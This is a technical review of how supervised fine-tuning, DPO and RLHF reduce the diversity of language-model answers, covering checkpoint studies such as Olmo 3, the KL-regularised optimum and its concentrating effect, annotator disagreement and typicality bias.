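Comparing a base model with the finished assistant can show that post-training narrowed its answers, but not which stage narrowed them. To find the stage, a researcher needs a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from the end of each stage. The researcher gives every checkpoint the same prompts and sampling settings, draws the same number of answers from each, and computes the same diversity score. The change in score from one checkpoint to the next is the effect of the stage between them.

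If diversity falls during a stage such as DPO, the cause could be the method itself or the particular pairs of answers the developers used. The size of the drop also depends on the order of the stages. A late stage can remove only the variety that earlier stages left, so a small loss during DPO doesn't show that DPO would remove little variety from a more varied model.

### The early case against RLHF

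The first people to look for the cause had no such checkpoints and often didn't know how a model had been trained. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, Janus (2022) compared davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. Asked "are bugs real?", the tuned model kept replying that there was no one answer, often giving the next token a probability above 99%. When Janus changed some words partway through an answer, the model usually returned to the same ending, that each individual must decide whether bugs are real. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense.

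The post's original title blamed RLHF. Janus then learned from several sources that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and added a correction. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply from early 2023, said that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, a form of supervised fine-tuning. In the reply's tests, text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97 when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, but text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, didn't. The reply argued that the KL penalty in RLHF should keep a model's spread of answers close to that of its starting model, whereas ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

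Neither side had much evidence. The reply relied on a handful of prompts and mainly measured how evenly a model spread its probability over the next token. One commenter objected that a model could have many options for each word and still end every story at a wedding party, as one early RLHF model did. Another pointed out that text-davinci-002 was built on a different base model, code-davinci-002, so some of its difference from davinci may not have come from tuning.

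In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) compared the training stages in a controlled experiment. RLHF models did better than supervised ones on inputs unlike their training data, but gave less varied answers. According to Shypula et al., the experiment used 7-billion-parameter models that summarized text, and RLHF reduced variety in both wording and meaning. So RLHF can narrow answers more than supervised fine-tuning does, a possibility doubted in the 2023 reply. But good summaries of one text should resemble each other, so this result doesn't show that RLHF removes readings.

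Another controlled comparison, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), looked separately at the spread of next-token probabilities and the variety of whole answers. Supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affected the two differently, so the 2023 reply and its critics could both have been right about what they measured.

Later studies still disagreed about which stage causes the loss of variety. Karouzos and colleagues cite one study that attributes the loss in reasoning tasks to supervised fine-tuning, one that attributes the loss in narratives to DPO, and one that attributes the loss in creative tasks to the reward stage.

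### Games and simulated people

Some tasks make a loss of variety easy to score. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, by Peter West and Christopher Potts, had versions of Llama 3.1 play hide-and-seek against a program. The model picked one of seven hiding places, and the program used the model's probabilities to search the most likely one. The model is hardest to find when it gives all seven places equal probability. The models also played rock-paper-scissors against a similar opponent.

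Three of the tuned versions were the successive stages of Tülu 3, so their scores can be compared stage by stage. Each score in the table is the percentage of rounds the model won minus the percentage it lost. Perfectly random play would score about 71 at hide-and-seek and 0 at rock-paper-scissors.

| Last stage of training | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B |
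|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 33.8 | 51.0 | −21.6 | −15.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −18.2 | 6.2 | −25.4 | −21.3 |
| DPO | −50.0 | −30.2 | −34.9 | −34.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | −55.2 | −33.6 | −40.1 | −33.6 |

Even within one family of models and one training recipe, the stage that caused the largest loss of variety depended on the task. In hide-and-seek, supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss, 45 to 52 points, and DPO caused a further loss of 32 to 36. In rock-paper-scissors, DPO caused a larger loss than supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning changed little in either game.

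West and Potts also asked each model 1,500 times for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models slightly favored 7, and all the tuned versions favored it much more. Meta's own tuned version gave 7 most of the time. Tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing preference. But a model that has a favorite number or is bad at hiding might still give several readings of a poem.

In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tested whether a model could stand in for a population of different people, which is closer to testing for differences in outlook. In one experiment, they had models play 150 people, some with an invented age, job and home town, and asked each simulated person twice which color they associated with words such as "chalk" and "obligation".

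Asking each simulated person the same question twice distinguishes real variety from noise. A real person's two answers tend to be closer to each other than to a stranger's. If a simulated person's two answers differ as much as answers from two different simulated people, the variety in the population is only noise. The measure of how much more answers differ between people than within one person averaged 15.8 for human participants, and no model reached that. Preference-tuned models generally scored the same as or lower than their counterparts without preference tuning, except for some Gemma models.

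Another experiment used questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, along with similar questions about American politicians. Only a few models showed as much variety as people did, and none of those was preference-tuned. People also differed from one another more in their concepts of politicians than in their concepts of animals, but the models generally didn't show this pattern.

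Most of the pairs in this study consist of an instruction-tuned model and a preference-tuned one. Comparing these comes closer to isolating the effect of preference tuning than comparing a preference-tuned model with a base model. But some pairs aren't successive checkpoints. For example, different developers tuned Mistral-Instruct and Zephyr from the same base model, so some of the difference between the two could come from their supervised data.

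### The Olmo 3 checkpoints

Karouzos and colleagues studied a much fuller set of checkpoints, 13 versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters each. These were the base model, three checkpoints from each of two full training branches, and six models that had only reinforcement learning after pretraining. Models in the Think branch write out their reasoning before they answer, while models in the Instruct branch answer directly. The 15 tasks included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about values, usually with 500 prompts each.

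The main score was the average distance between the embeddings of answers to the same prompt. The researchers removed the written reasoning first, so the score covers only final answers. Sampling the base model at a temperature of 0.6, instead of the 1.0 its developers recommend, lowered its score by only about 11%.

The table shows how much of the base model's diversity each stage removed or restored, averaged over the tasks. The changes are in percentage points of the base model's score.

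| Branch | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The two full branches end up with similar diversity but lose it at different stages. Think loses nearly all of it at supervised fine-tuning, while Instruct loses a large share at DPO as well. DPO removes less from Think partly because Think has little diversity left by then, but it also removes a smaller proportion of what remains, about 11% in Think compared with 37% in Instruct.

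Both branches used the same sequence of methods, so the methods alone can't explain the difference. Karouzos and colleagues point to the training data. Think's supervised stage used about 2.3 million examples generated by only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT. A model trained to imitate two similar models would plausibly learn a narrow range of answers. The researchers therefore recommend using examples from many different models, but they didn't test this by varying the number of sources and keeping everything else fixed.

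The branches are also harder to compare than the table suggests, because Instruct's supervised stage started from the Think checkpoint instead of the base model. That checkpoint had already lost 62% of its diversity, and training on the broader Instruct data reduced the loss to 38%. This is hopeful, because it shows that more fine-tuning can restore some diversity. But nobody knows how much diversity the Instruct data would have removed from the base model.

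The 93% for reinforcement learning alone needs similar caution, because those models were much weaker. They solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark, compared with 93% for the finished Think model. A language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, so they may have kept their variety on such tasks largely because training had hardly changed how they did them. The type of reward may also have mattered. One model rewarded for working code kept 88% of the base model's diversity on average, while the one rewarded for following instructions kept 99%. But a second model rewarded for code, trained for longer, was more varied than the first on most tasks, so the type of reward can't be the whole explanation.

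None of the 13 models went through RLHF in the usual sense, with a reward model trained on human judgments. The study's only preference tuning was DPO, so the results can't show whether RLHF would have removed more variety than DPO did, or at what point.

### Questions about values

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The task most relevant to readings is PRISM, a collection of prompts on which people's values differ. The finished Think model lost 78% of the base model's diversity there, and the Instruct model lost about as much. By the Vendi score, 16 answers from the base model were equivalent to 4.6 completely different ones, and 16 from either finished model to about 1.6.

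Most of that loss came before preference tuning. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for 75 points in Think and 65 in Instruct, and DPO for only 3 and 11. This fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that Olmo 3's advice was already much more reassuring after the supervised stage. It is also the best evidence so far that preference tuning is not the main cause of narrowing on contested questions, at least in this family of models.

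The result was the opposite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions. The Instruct branch lost only 8 points at supervised fine-tuning and 48 at DPO. A developer who wants to protect variety therefore can't assume that a stage is harmless because it did little damage on a different task.

The PRISM figure measures distance between texts, so it also doesn't mean that the models lost 78% of their readings. Some of the distance between the base model's answers probably came from off-topic answers. On a separate measure of contradiction, the Think model's answers still contradicted each other on balance, while the Instruct model's no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the Think model's contradictions reflected several genuine positions or just inconsistency.

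They also warn that their scores can't show which perspectives disappeared. Suppose a base model gives four positions on euthanasia and the tuned model gives two. A distance score may show that something changed, but not whether the missing positions were religious, libertarian or confused. A model could even lose a minority view and keep a high score if it expressed the remaining views differently enough.

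### Switching off the reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the Think models gave uniform answers because writing out their reasoning led them to the same conclusion each time. They started each answer with an empty reasoning section, so that the model went straight to its reply. The finished model's accuracy on algebra problems fell from 77% to 49%, but its diversity score on PRISM rose only from 0.091 to 0.102, compared with 0.408 for the base model. They conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights rather than in the format of its answers.

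They also report that variety didn't recover on any task, but their scores show exceptions. For summaries of Reddit posts, turning off reasoning doubled the finished Think model's variety score from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. Much of this extra variety may have come from worse summaries, since a judge preferred the model's summaries to the reference ones only 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2% with reasoning.

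The conclusion holds up better for value questions, where switching off the reasoning clearly didn't bring back the base model's variety. But the paper also states that changes at the time of use alone can't address diversity collapse. The failure of one such change doesn't show that others, such as asking for several readings, would fail too.

### Whether the lost variety was worth having

All of these comparisons count it as a loss when repeated answers become more alike. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that this is mostly mistaken. In their view, a tuned model drops useless answers and combines the useful ones into a single longer answer, so the variety moves from the set of samples into each answer.

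One study compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 contested yes-or-no questions, sampling five answers to each. The base model mostly answered either yes or no, and its position often changed between samples. The chat model usually presented both sides. Its answers averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the base model, and GPT-4 rated their helpfulness 4.8 out of 5, compared with 2.2.

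If this explanation is complete, most users gain from tuning. They get both sides of the argument in one answer from the chat model, instead of getting one side from the base model and perhaps not learning that there is another.

Lake and colleagues also checked whether tuning had suppressed anything useful. On 50 open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated how helpful each base model answer was and how much of it the chat model's answer covered. The base answers with the most information missing from the chat answers tended to be the least helpful, as one would expect if tuning had removed mainly unhelpful content.

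The random-number experiment offers some indirect support. When West and Potts asked for ten random numbers in one answer, rather than one at a time, three of the four tuned 70-billion-parameter models spread their numbers more evenly over the range than the base model did. Tuning had made these three more repetitive only across separate answers. The smaller tuned models, however, still spread their numbers much less evenly than their base model.

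Something of value may have been lost. Helpfulness scores may be lower for short or one-sided answers, so a brief defense of an unusual position could count as junk. An answer that presents "both" sides may also leave out a third, and a question such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark shouldn't get a two-sided answer. The reply that Janus kept getting about bugs might also pass as balanced, though saying that everyone must decide for themselves doesn't explain anyone's view. On OvertonBench, single answers from tuned models failed to satisfy most of the opinion groups.

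Lake and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion parameters in English, and they caution against taking their results as evidence that models handle diverse viewpoints well in high-stakes settings. Their comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it doesn't show at which stage answers begin to include several views.

Shypula et al. object instead that variety among bad answers has little practical value. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks and drew 32 programs for each. A program counted only if it ran without errors on every test input, and two programs counted as different only if they produced different outputs.

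Suppose a base model and a tuned model each write 32 programs. Five of the base model's programs run, and all five do different things. Of the tuned model's programs, 28 run, but many are duplicates and they do only 12 different things. The tuned model is more repetitive but still gives the user more distinct working programs. The study found roughly this pattern. Every type of post-training increased the number of distinct working programs, and models with preference tuning generally did better than models with supervised fine-tuning alone.

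When the researchers looked only at the programs that worked, the preference-tuned models had more duplicates than the supervised ones. They gave users more variety overall only because they wrote many more working programs. The study therefore supports both sides of the argument over whether preference tuning reduces variety.

The study's result for stories is harder to interpret. A language model scored each story's quality and the difference between each pair, and the researchers multiplied these scores together. For example, if the quality of both stories in a pair rose from 0.4 to 0.8 while the difference between them fell from 0.6 to 0.3, the combined score would double from about 0.10 to 0.19. In the study, the combined score rose with preference tuning, but the difference between stories fell sharply. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the reader wants better stories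 or more varied ones.

### Separating errors from narrowing

Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate the two effects on six tasks with checkable answers. They compared how much diversity fell among all answers with how much it fell among correct answers only. If tuning had only removed errors, the correct answers would have stayed as varied as before.

On a test of following precise instructions, about 83% of the fall in variety remained when the researchers counted only correct answers. On the three mathematics tasks, the figure was 57% to 64%. It was below 10% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, but the base model solved only about 23 of them even with 16 attempts, so there were few correct answers to compare.

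The paper's figure of 38% for MBPP, a second set of programming problems, doesn't match its own scores. In the Instruct branch, diversity fell by 0.222 among all answers and by 0.138 among correct ones, so about 62% of the fall was narrowing among correct answers. The 38% appears to be the share due to errors.

These results rule out the strongest form of the quality-control argument, at least for tasks with checkable answers, because tuned models lose some variety even among good answers. Shypula et al. also found this with working programs. Sometimes there was little variety to lose, though. On GSM8K, the base model's correct solutions were equivalent to only 1.7 completely different ones.

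The split doesn't test Lake and colleagues' explanation on the questions they studied. It covers mathematics, code and precise instructions, where a program can identify the answers to discard. No program can do that for PRISM or for the meaning of a poem, so we don't know how much of the 78% loss on value questions was nonsense and how much was views. The split also doesn't test whether the views moved into longer answers, which the Olmo 3 study would still count as lost diversity.

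To settle this, a researcher would need to list the reasonable readings of each question and return to the same checkpoints. After discarding answers that contain none of the listed readings, they would count how many appear in a typical answer and how many appear across all the samples. If supervised fine-tuning raised the number per answer and left the total unchanged, Lake and colleagues would be right about that stage. If the total fell, the researcher could also use the list to see which readings had been lost.

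## Why preference tuning concentrates answers

RLHF and DPO train a model toward a goal with an exact mathematical solution. Under common settings, that solution gives almost all the probability to the highest-scoring reading, even if its lead is small. This would happen even with careful annotators, an accurate reward model and flawless training.

### The objective and its solution

For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability of answer y before preference tuning, and π(y) its probability afterwards. The starting model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning already, so π₀ isn't quite the base model. If r(y) is the reward for answer y, RLHF looks for the π that maximizes

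J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first part is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, where

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

This quantity is 0 if training has changed nothing, and it grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Some papers, such as *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026), use β for the inverse of its weight, so a larger β there means a weaker penalty.

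To solve the problem, define a new distribution

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z. When this replaces r(y) in the objective, the π₀ terms cancel and leave

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Training can't change the first term, and KL is never negative, so the best possible model is π* itself. Its probabilities are the starting probabilities multiplied by exp(reward/β). For any two answers a and b,

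π*(a)/π*(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] × exp([r(a) − r(b)]/β)

A difference in reward thus becomes a ratio of probabilities, and a small β makes that ratio enormous.

### From a small majority to near-unanimity

Suppose annotators compare two equally well-written answers about Frost's "The Road Not Taken". One reads the poem as praise for going one's own way, the other reads it as gentle mockery, and 60% of annotators prefer the first. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the odds of an annotator preferring answer a to answer b are exp(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the reward score. Odds of 60 to 40 are 1.5, so a reward model that fits these annotators perfectly scores the praise answer higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

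If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, the odds after tuning are 1.5 to the power of 1/β. With β = 1, the tuned model answers 60/40, just as the annotators do. With β = 0.1, the odds rise to about 58 to 1, and the model gives the praise answer 98% of the time. The effective number of readings falls from 2 before tuning to 1.09, even though the annotators' opinions are the same as with β = 1. With β = 10, the model stays at about 51/49 and hardly reflects the annotators' preference.

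Disagreement on this scale is normal. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two early RLHF projects that used trained annotators.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten is equivalent to dividing β by ten. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes β = 0.001 as common. At that setting, if two answers start out equally likely, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

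*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula and concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, since every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. The probability does stay above zero, but it can be so low that the answer rarely appears. In the Frost example with β = 0.1, the mockery answer keeps a probability of 1.7%, and a researcher who drew twenty answers would miss it about 71% of the time. For the same reason, the early defense of RLHF, that its KL penalty should preserve a model's spread of answers, works only if β is large compared with the differences in reward.

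Real training runs usually stop before they reach the exact solution, so a tuned model may keep more variety than the formula implies. But the predicted trend does appear in practice. Dierking and colleagues trained models to favor one side of questions about cultural values, such as individual freedom against group loyalty. They found that the favored side became more dominant in the models' default answers with more training steps or a weaker penalty.

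The formula applies to whole answers, and many answers can express the same reading. A reading's share after tuning is proportional to its starting share times the average of exp(reward/β) over the answers that express it. When β is small, the few highest-reward answers dominate that average. The mockery reading could therefore disappear because the model tends to phrase it bluntly, even if annotators don't object to the reading itself.

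### A starting model with a favorite

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for a tuned model that virtually disregards minority preferences. The simplest case has no KL penalty. If 51% of annotators prefer one answer and the reward model reflects this accurately, the tuned model maximizes reward by always giving that answer. The 60/40 example with a small β is a milder version of the same effect.

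They mainly argue, though, that the KL penalty can itself cause preference collapse. The penalty pulls the tuned model toward the starting model, which may already have a strong favorite that annotators don't share. The table shows the praise reading's share after tuning if 60% of annotators preferred it, for three starting shares.

| Share before tuning | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
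| 50% | 51% | 60% | 98% | 99.97% |
| 10% | 10% | 14% | 87% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 1% | 1.5% | 37% | 97% |

With β = 1, the tuned model matches the annotators' proportions only if it gave both readings equally often before tuning. If it gave the praise reading 10% of the time before tuning, it gives it 14% of the time afterwards, although most annotators prefer it. Lowering β raises that share, but soon raises it too far. The two readings are equally common at β = 0.18, according to a condition that GX-Chen and colleagues derive. At β = 0.05, the mockery reading, which the model gave 90% of the time before tuning, has almost disappeared. A developer would need a different β for every question to keep both readings at the annotators' proportions.

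Xiao and colleagues measured how uneven starting models are by sampling two answers to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and comparing the probabilities the model gave them. One answer was often far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences between the same answers were much more even. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the gap in probability may come from differences in length, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each added token lowers it.

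If length is the reason, this result is weaker evidence about readings than about answers. Any particular long essay on Frost's irony is very improbable, but a vast number of such essays are possible, and their probabilities add up. The model could give one text a much higher probability than another and still give equal probability to the readings they express.

### What averaging over annotators hides

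So far, the reward has accurately recorded how annotators split, but a 60/40 split can arise in several ways. Annotators might belong to two camps that are each certain of their reading. They might all be torn, with each leaning slightly toward reading the poem as praise. Or everyone who read the poem carefully might agree, and the other 40% might have skimmed it. The reward model learns the same reward gap of 0.41 in every case, although a developer would want to keep both readings in the first two cases and probably not in the third.

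*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing information "hidden context". The term covers anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly helps most users but badly hurts the few who need the grant.

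Comparisons record which answer people preferred, but not how strongly. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers an answer's benefit by one point for the 80% of students who are well off and raises it by ten points for the other 20%. Mentioning it then raises the average benefit by 1.2 points. But the answer that mentions it loses 80% of comparisons, so its reward is lower by ln 4, and with β = 0.1 the tuned model omits the grant by odds of about a million to one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

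They also prove that, with enough data, a standard reward model instead ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the alternatives on average. An answer that nobody likes best can score highest under this rule. Suppose a model gives four answers about Frost's poem equally often. Three argue that the poem expresses praise, mockery and regret, respectively, and the fourth says that everyone must find their own meaning. Each of the three readings is the favorite of a third of annotators, but all annotators rank the noncommittal answer second and the other two readings tied for last.

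The noncommittal answer then beats each reading in two thirds of comparisons, so its reward is higher by ln 2. With β = 1, the tuned model gives the noncommittal answer 40% of the time and each reading 20% of the time. With β = 0.1, it gives the noncommittal answer 99.7% of the time. Because the annotators split three ways, the model almost never offers any of their readings. This may be one reason why some tuned models' answers to contested questions seem neutral but satisfy few people.

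Hidden context can leave detectable traces. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They used a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in estimated scores when the models were trained on the helpfulness judgments alone, 77% with the harmlessness judgments alone, and 53% with both. The drop for the combined data shows that the judgments mixed two standards, even though the reward model had no labels for them. The experiment did not involve disagreements about interpretation, but the same method could flag questions on which annotators split into groups.

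### Reversing the penalty

The KL penalty in standard RLHF, called reverse KL, averages over the tuned model's own answers. It heavily penalizes giving answers that the starting model rarely gave, but penalizes dropping answers that the starting model did give less. Forward KL averages over the starting model's answers instead, and the penalty grows without limit as the tuned model's probability of giving any of them approaches zero. A common view is therefore that reverse KL makes a model settle on one type of answer and that forward KL would preserve several.

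GX-Chen and colleagues show that switching to forward KL doesn't solve the problem. Each direction has its own ideal solution, and either solution can be spread out or concentrated depending on β, the rewards and the starting model. With a weak penalty and unequal rewards, both concentrate. For forward KL, the solution is

π(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number larger than any reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1.

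In the 60/40 example, this gives about 89/11 with β = 0.1 and 99/1 with β = 0.01. Forward KL still concentrates the answers, but much more slowly than reverse KL, which with β = 0.01 would give the minority reading less than one chance in 10¹⁷. The direction of the penalty can't guarantee variety, but in this example forward KL leaves the minority reading rare, while reverse KL practically eliminates it.

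Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, still blame reverse KL, arguing that it makes a model concentrate on some high-probability regions of its target and neglect others. GX-Chen and colleagues counter this kind of argument by saying that a flexible enough model can match its target with either direction of KL. Both explanations can hold, since one concerns how well training reaches the target and the other concerns the target's shape.

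### When rewards are equal

Equal rewards only preserve the balance between answers that the starting model had. If two answers have the same reward, the exponential terms in the formula cancel, so the odds between them are the same after tuning as before. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this holds for either direction of KL and for any β.

The usual case is reinforcement learning with a checkable reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method 45% of the time, solves it by a rare method 5% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. Ideal training with a weak penalty removes the errors and leaves the methods at 90% and 10%, the same nine-to-one ratio as before. Training never corrects for the rare method's low starting share, which is why GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy adds reward to good answers that the starting model seldom gives.

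Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, think that equal rewards are worse than this. They look at the path training takes instead of where it should end up. A model learns from the answers it samples, so it practices common answers more often than rare ones. In their simplified model without a KL penalty, the odds between two outcomes i and j change over time according to

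d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where pᵢ is the current probability of outcome i and aᵢ is how far its reward exceeds the model's average. If two outcomes have equal rewards above the average, the more common one pulls further ahead, which makes it pull ahead faster.

They call collapse inevitable under this process, but the equation also limits how fast it happens. Once nearly every answer is correct, no answer is much better than average, and the drift nearly stops. Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong and the correct ones split 60/40 between two solutions. If the wrong answers count as a single outcome, the equation gives a split of about 73/27 by the time only 5% are wrong, which is a real loss of variety but far from collapse.

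In a toy test by Sinha and colleagues, a program moved around a grid with four equally rewarded regions. Trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, it went to just one region in most attempts, even with a bonus for varied behavior. Without a KL penalty, nothing pulls such a model back toward its starting probabilities, though in theory adding one eventually would.

### Typicality bias

Preference tuning can also give equally good answers different rewards. *Verbalized Sampling* attributes this to typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before and to trust text that is easy to process. An annotator may therefore pick the more familiar-sounding of two equally good answers.

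The paper models the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π₀(y)

leaving out a noise term that cancels later. Here r_true is how good the answer really is, and α is the strength of the bias. The base model's probability for a text stands in for how typical it is, and the paper uses the same base model as the starting point for tuning. Putting this reward into the solution gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

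Without the bias, γ is 1, and equally good answers keep their starting odds. The bias raises γ above 1, which makes the more common of these answers even more likely, just as lowering the temperature would. If the starting model gives two equally good answers 70% and 30% of the time, γ = 2 makes the split 84/16, and γ = 5 makes it 99/1.

The researchers tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer with the higher average probability per token tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using the base version of GLM 4.5. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when the difference in typicality was one standard deviation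 above average than when it was one standard deviation below.

This is good evidence that annotators favor typical text, but some of that preference may not be bias. One of two equally correct answers can be clearer or better organized, and clear writing may also be more probable under a base model. If so, part of α measures real quality.

The estimate also can't go directly into the formula for γ. The researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, summed over all its tokens. The two are the same for a one-token answer, where α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 give a γ of 6.7. For two answers of 100 tokens each, the same estimate gives a γ of only about 1.06, which would turn a 70/30 split into 71/29. With β = 0.001, γ would be 6.7 for those answers too. The paper establishes that typicality affects ratings, but how much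 it narrows long answers depends heavily on the penalty β.

In a second test, the researchers measured how often five base models gave the preferred answer in a pair a higher probability than the other answer. Across four preference datasets, the rate ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, and all but the lowest of the 20 figures are clearly above chance. The researchers didn't match these answers for quality, so this test is weaker evidence of bias. It does suggest that the pattern isn't limited to people, because GPT-4 supplied the judgments in one of the datasets and the figures there were 57.5% to 60.2%.

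Typicality bias fits the finding that tuning exaggerated base models' tendency to pick the number 7. It seems to fit less well with the Chinese phrase for which tuning reversed Qwen3-14B's usual translation. Raising probabilities to a power can't change which of two answers is more common, but it can change which of two readings is. It acts on each wording separately, which puts a reading that people can express in many ways at a disadvantage. Suppose one reading has a 70% share spread evenly over seven wordings, and another has 30% in a single wording. With γ = 2, the weights are 7 × 0.1² = 0.07 and 0.3² = 0.09, so the second reading leads with 56%.

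### Why imitation narrows too

Supervised fine-tuning has no reward and usually no KL penalty, so it needs a separate explanation. It minimizes −ln π(y) for the example answer y. If the only example answer to a question about Frost's poem reads it as praise, the loss is 0.69 when the model gives that answer half the time, 0.05 when it does so 95% of the time, and 0 only when it always does. Dierking and colleagues note that the ideal solution therefore puts all the probability on the example. If the data contained many answers to the same question, the ideal model would reproduce their proportions, so the method copies any narrowness in the data but doesn't itself favor the majority answer.

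Tuning can also affect answers to questions that aren't in the data. When Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned three models on one-sided answers to questions about cultural values, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all the test questions, including those about work and family, which the training data left out. They did so even when the original model had leaned the other way. Because the data was one-sided by design, the experiment shows how far a narrow signal can spread, not how narrow ordinary training data is.

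Training on text from a few models can accidentally supply such a signal. If two teacher models read Frost's poem as praise in 95% and 90% of their answers, a student trained equally on both will learn to give that reading about 92% of the time. Adding teachers helps only if they disagree, and Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that models from different developers often agree.

### How DPO departs from its ideal

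DPO, which has the same ideal solution as RLHF, uses the formula for π* in reverse, reading an implied reward off the model's own probabilities. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, it minimizes

−ln σ(β ln[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β ln[π(l)/π₀(l)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). If many annotators judged the same two answers and split 60/40, the minimum would be at the same odds as before, 1.5 to the power of 1/β.

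However, a dataset often has only one judgment per pair, so the preference looks unanimous. The loss then keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens, whatever the value of β. The 60/40 split can still have an effect if the data contains similar pairs with opposite verdicts and the model generalizes between them. Otherwise, the main limit is how long the developer trains. A reward model trained on single judgments has a similar problem, but RLHF still applies its KL penalty separately afterwards.

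DPO's loss also depends only on how likely the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one, so both can become less likely. Suppose each starts at 10%, and training takes the preferred answer to 5% and the rejected one to 0.1%. The preferred answer is now 50 times as likely as the other, so the loss falls. But almost 15% of the probability has moved to answers that nobody compared, which could include another reading or nonsense. Karouzos and colleagues cite research that found such shifts to unintended answers, and other research that found DPO's updates mainly suppress the rejected answer.

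### Checking the explanations against the training stages

The explanations based on rewards and annotators concern preference tuning, so they can't directly explain Olmo 3's largest loss of variety on value questions, which happened during supervised fine-tuning. The narrow-data explanation fits that loss best. It correctly predicts that Think, with its two teachers, would lose more variety than Instruct, and that Instruct's broader data would restore some of what Think had lost.

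The formula for π* predicts that preference tuning will usually narrow answers further, as DPO did on average in both branches. Under the same formula, tuning can instead spread answers out when the rewards favor answers that were rare. DPO slightly increased variety on three of Think's mathematics and coding tasks and on GSM8K in Instruct. Typicality bias alone would predict a loss of variety on those tasks too, at least among equally good answers.

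Olmo 3 is a poor test of the explanations that depend on human annotators, because its preference data came largely from pairing a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's. The Instruct branch also used pairs judged by GPT. DPO removed more variety from that branch, possibly because GPT shares people's taste for typical text, but the branches differed in too many other ways to attribute this to the GPT judgments.

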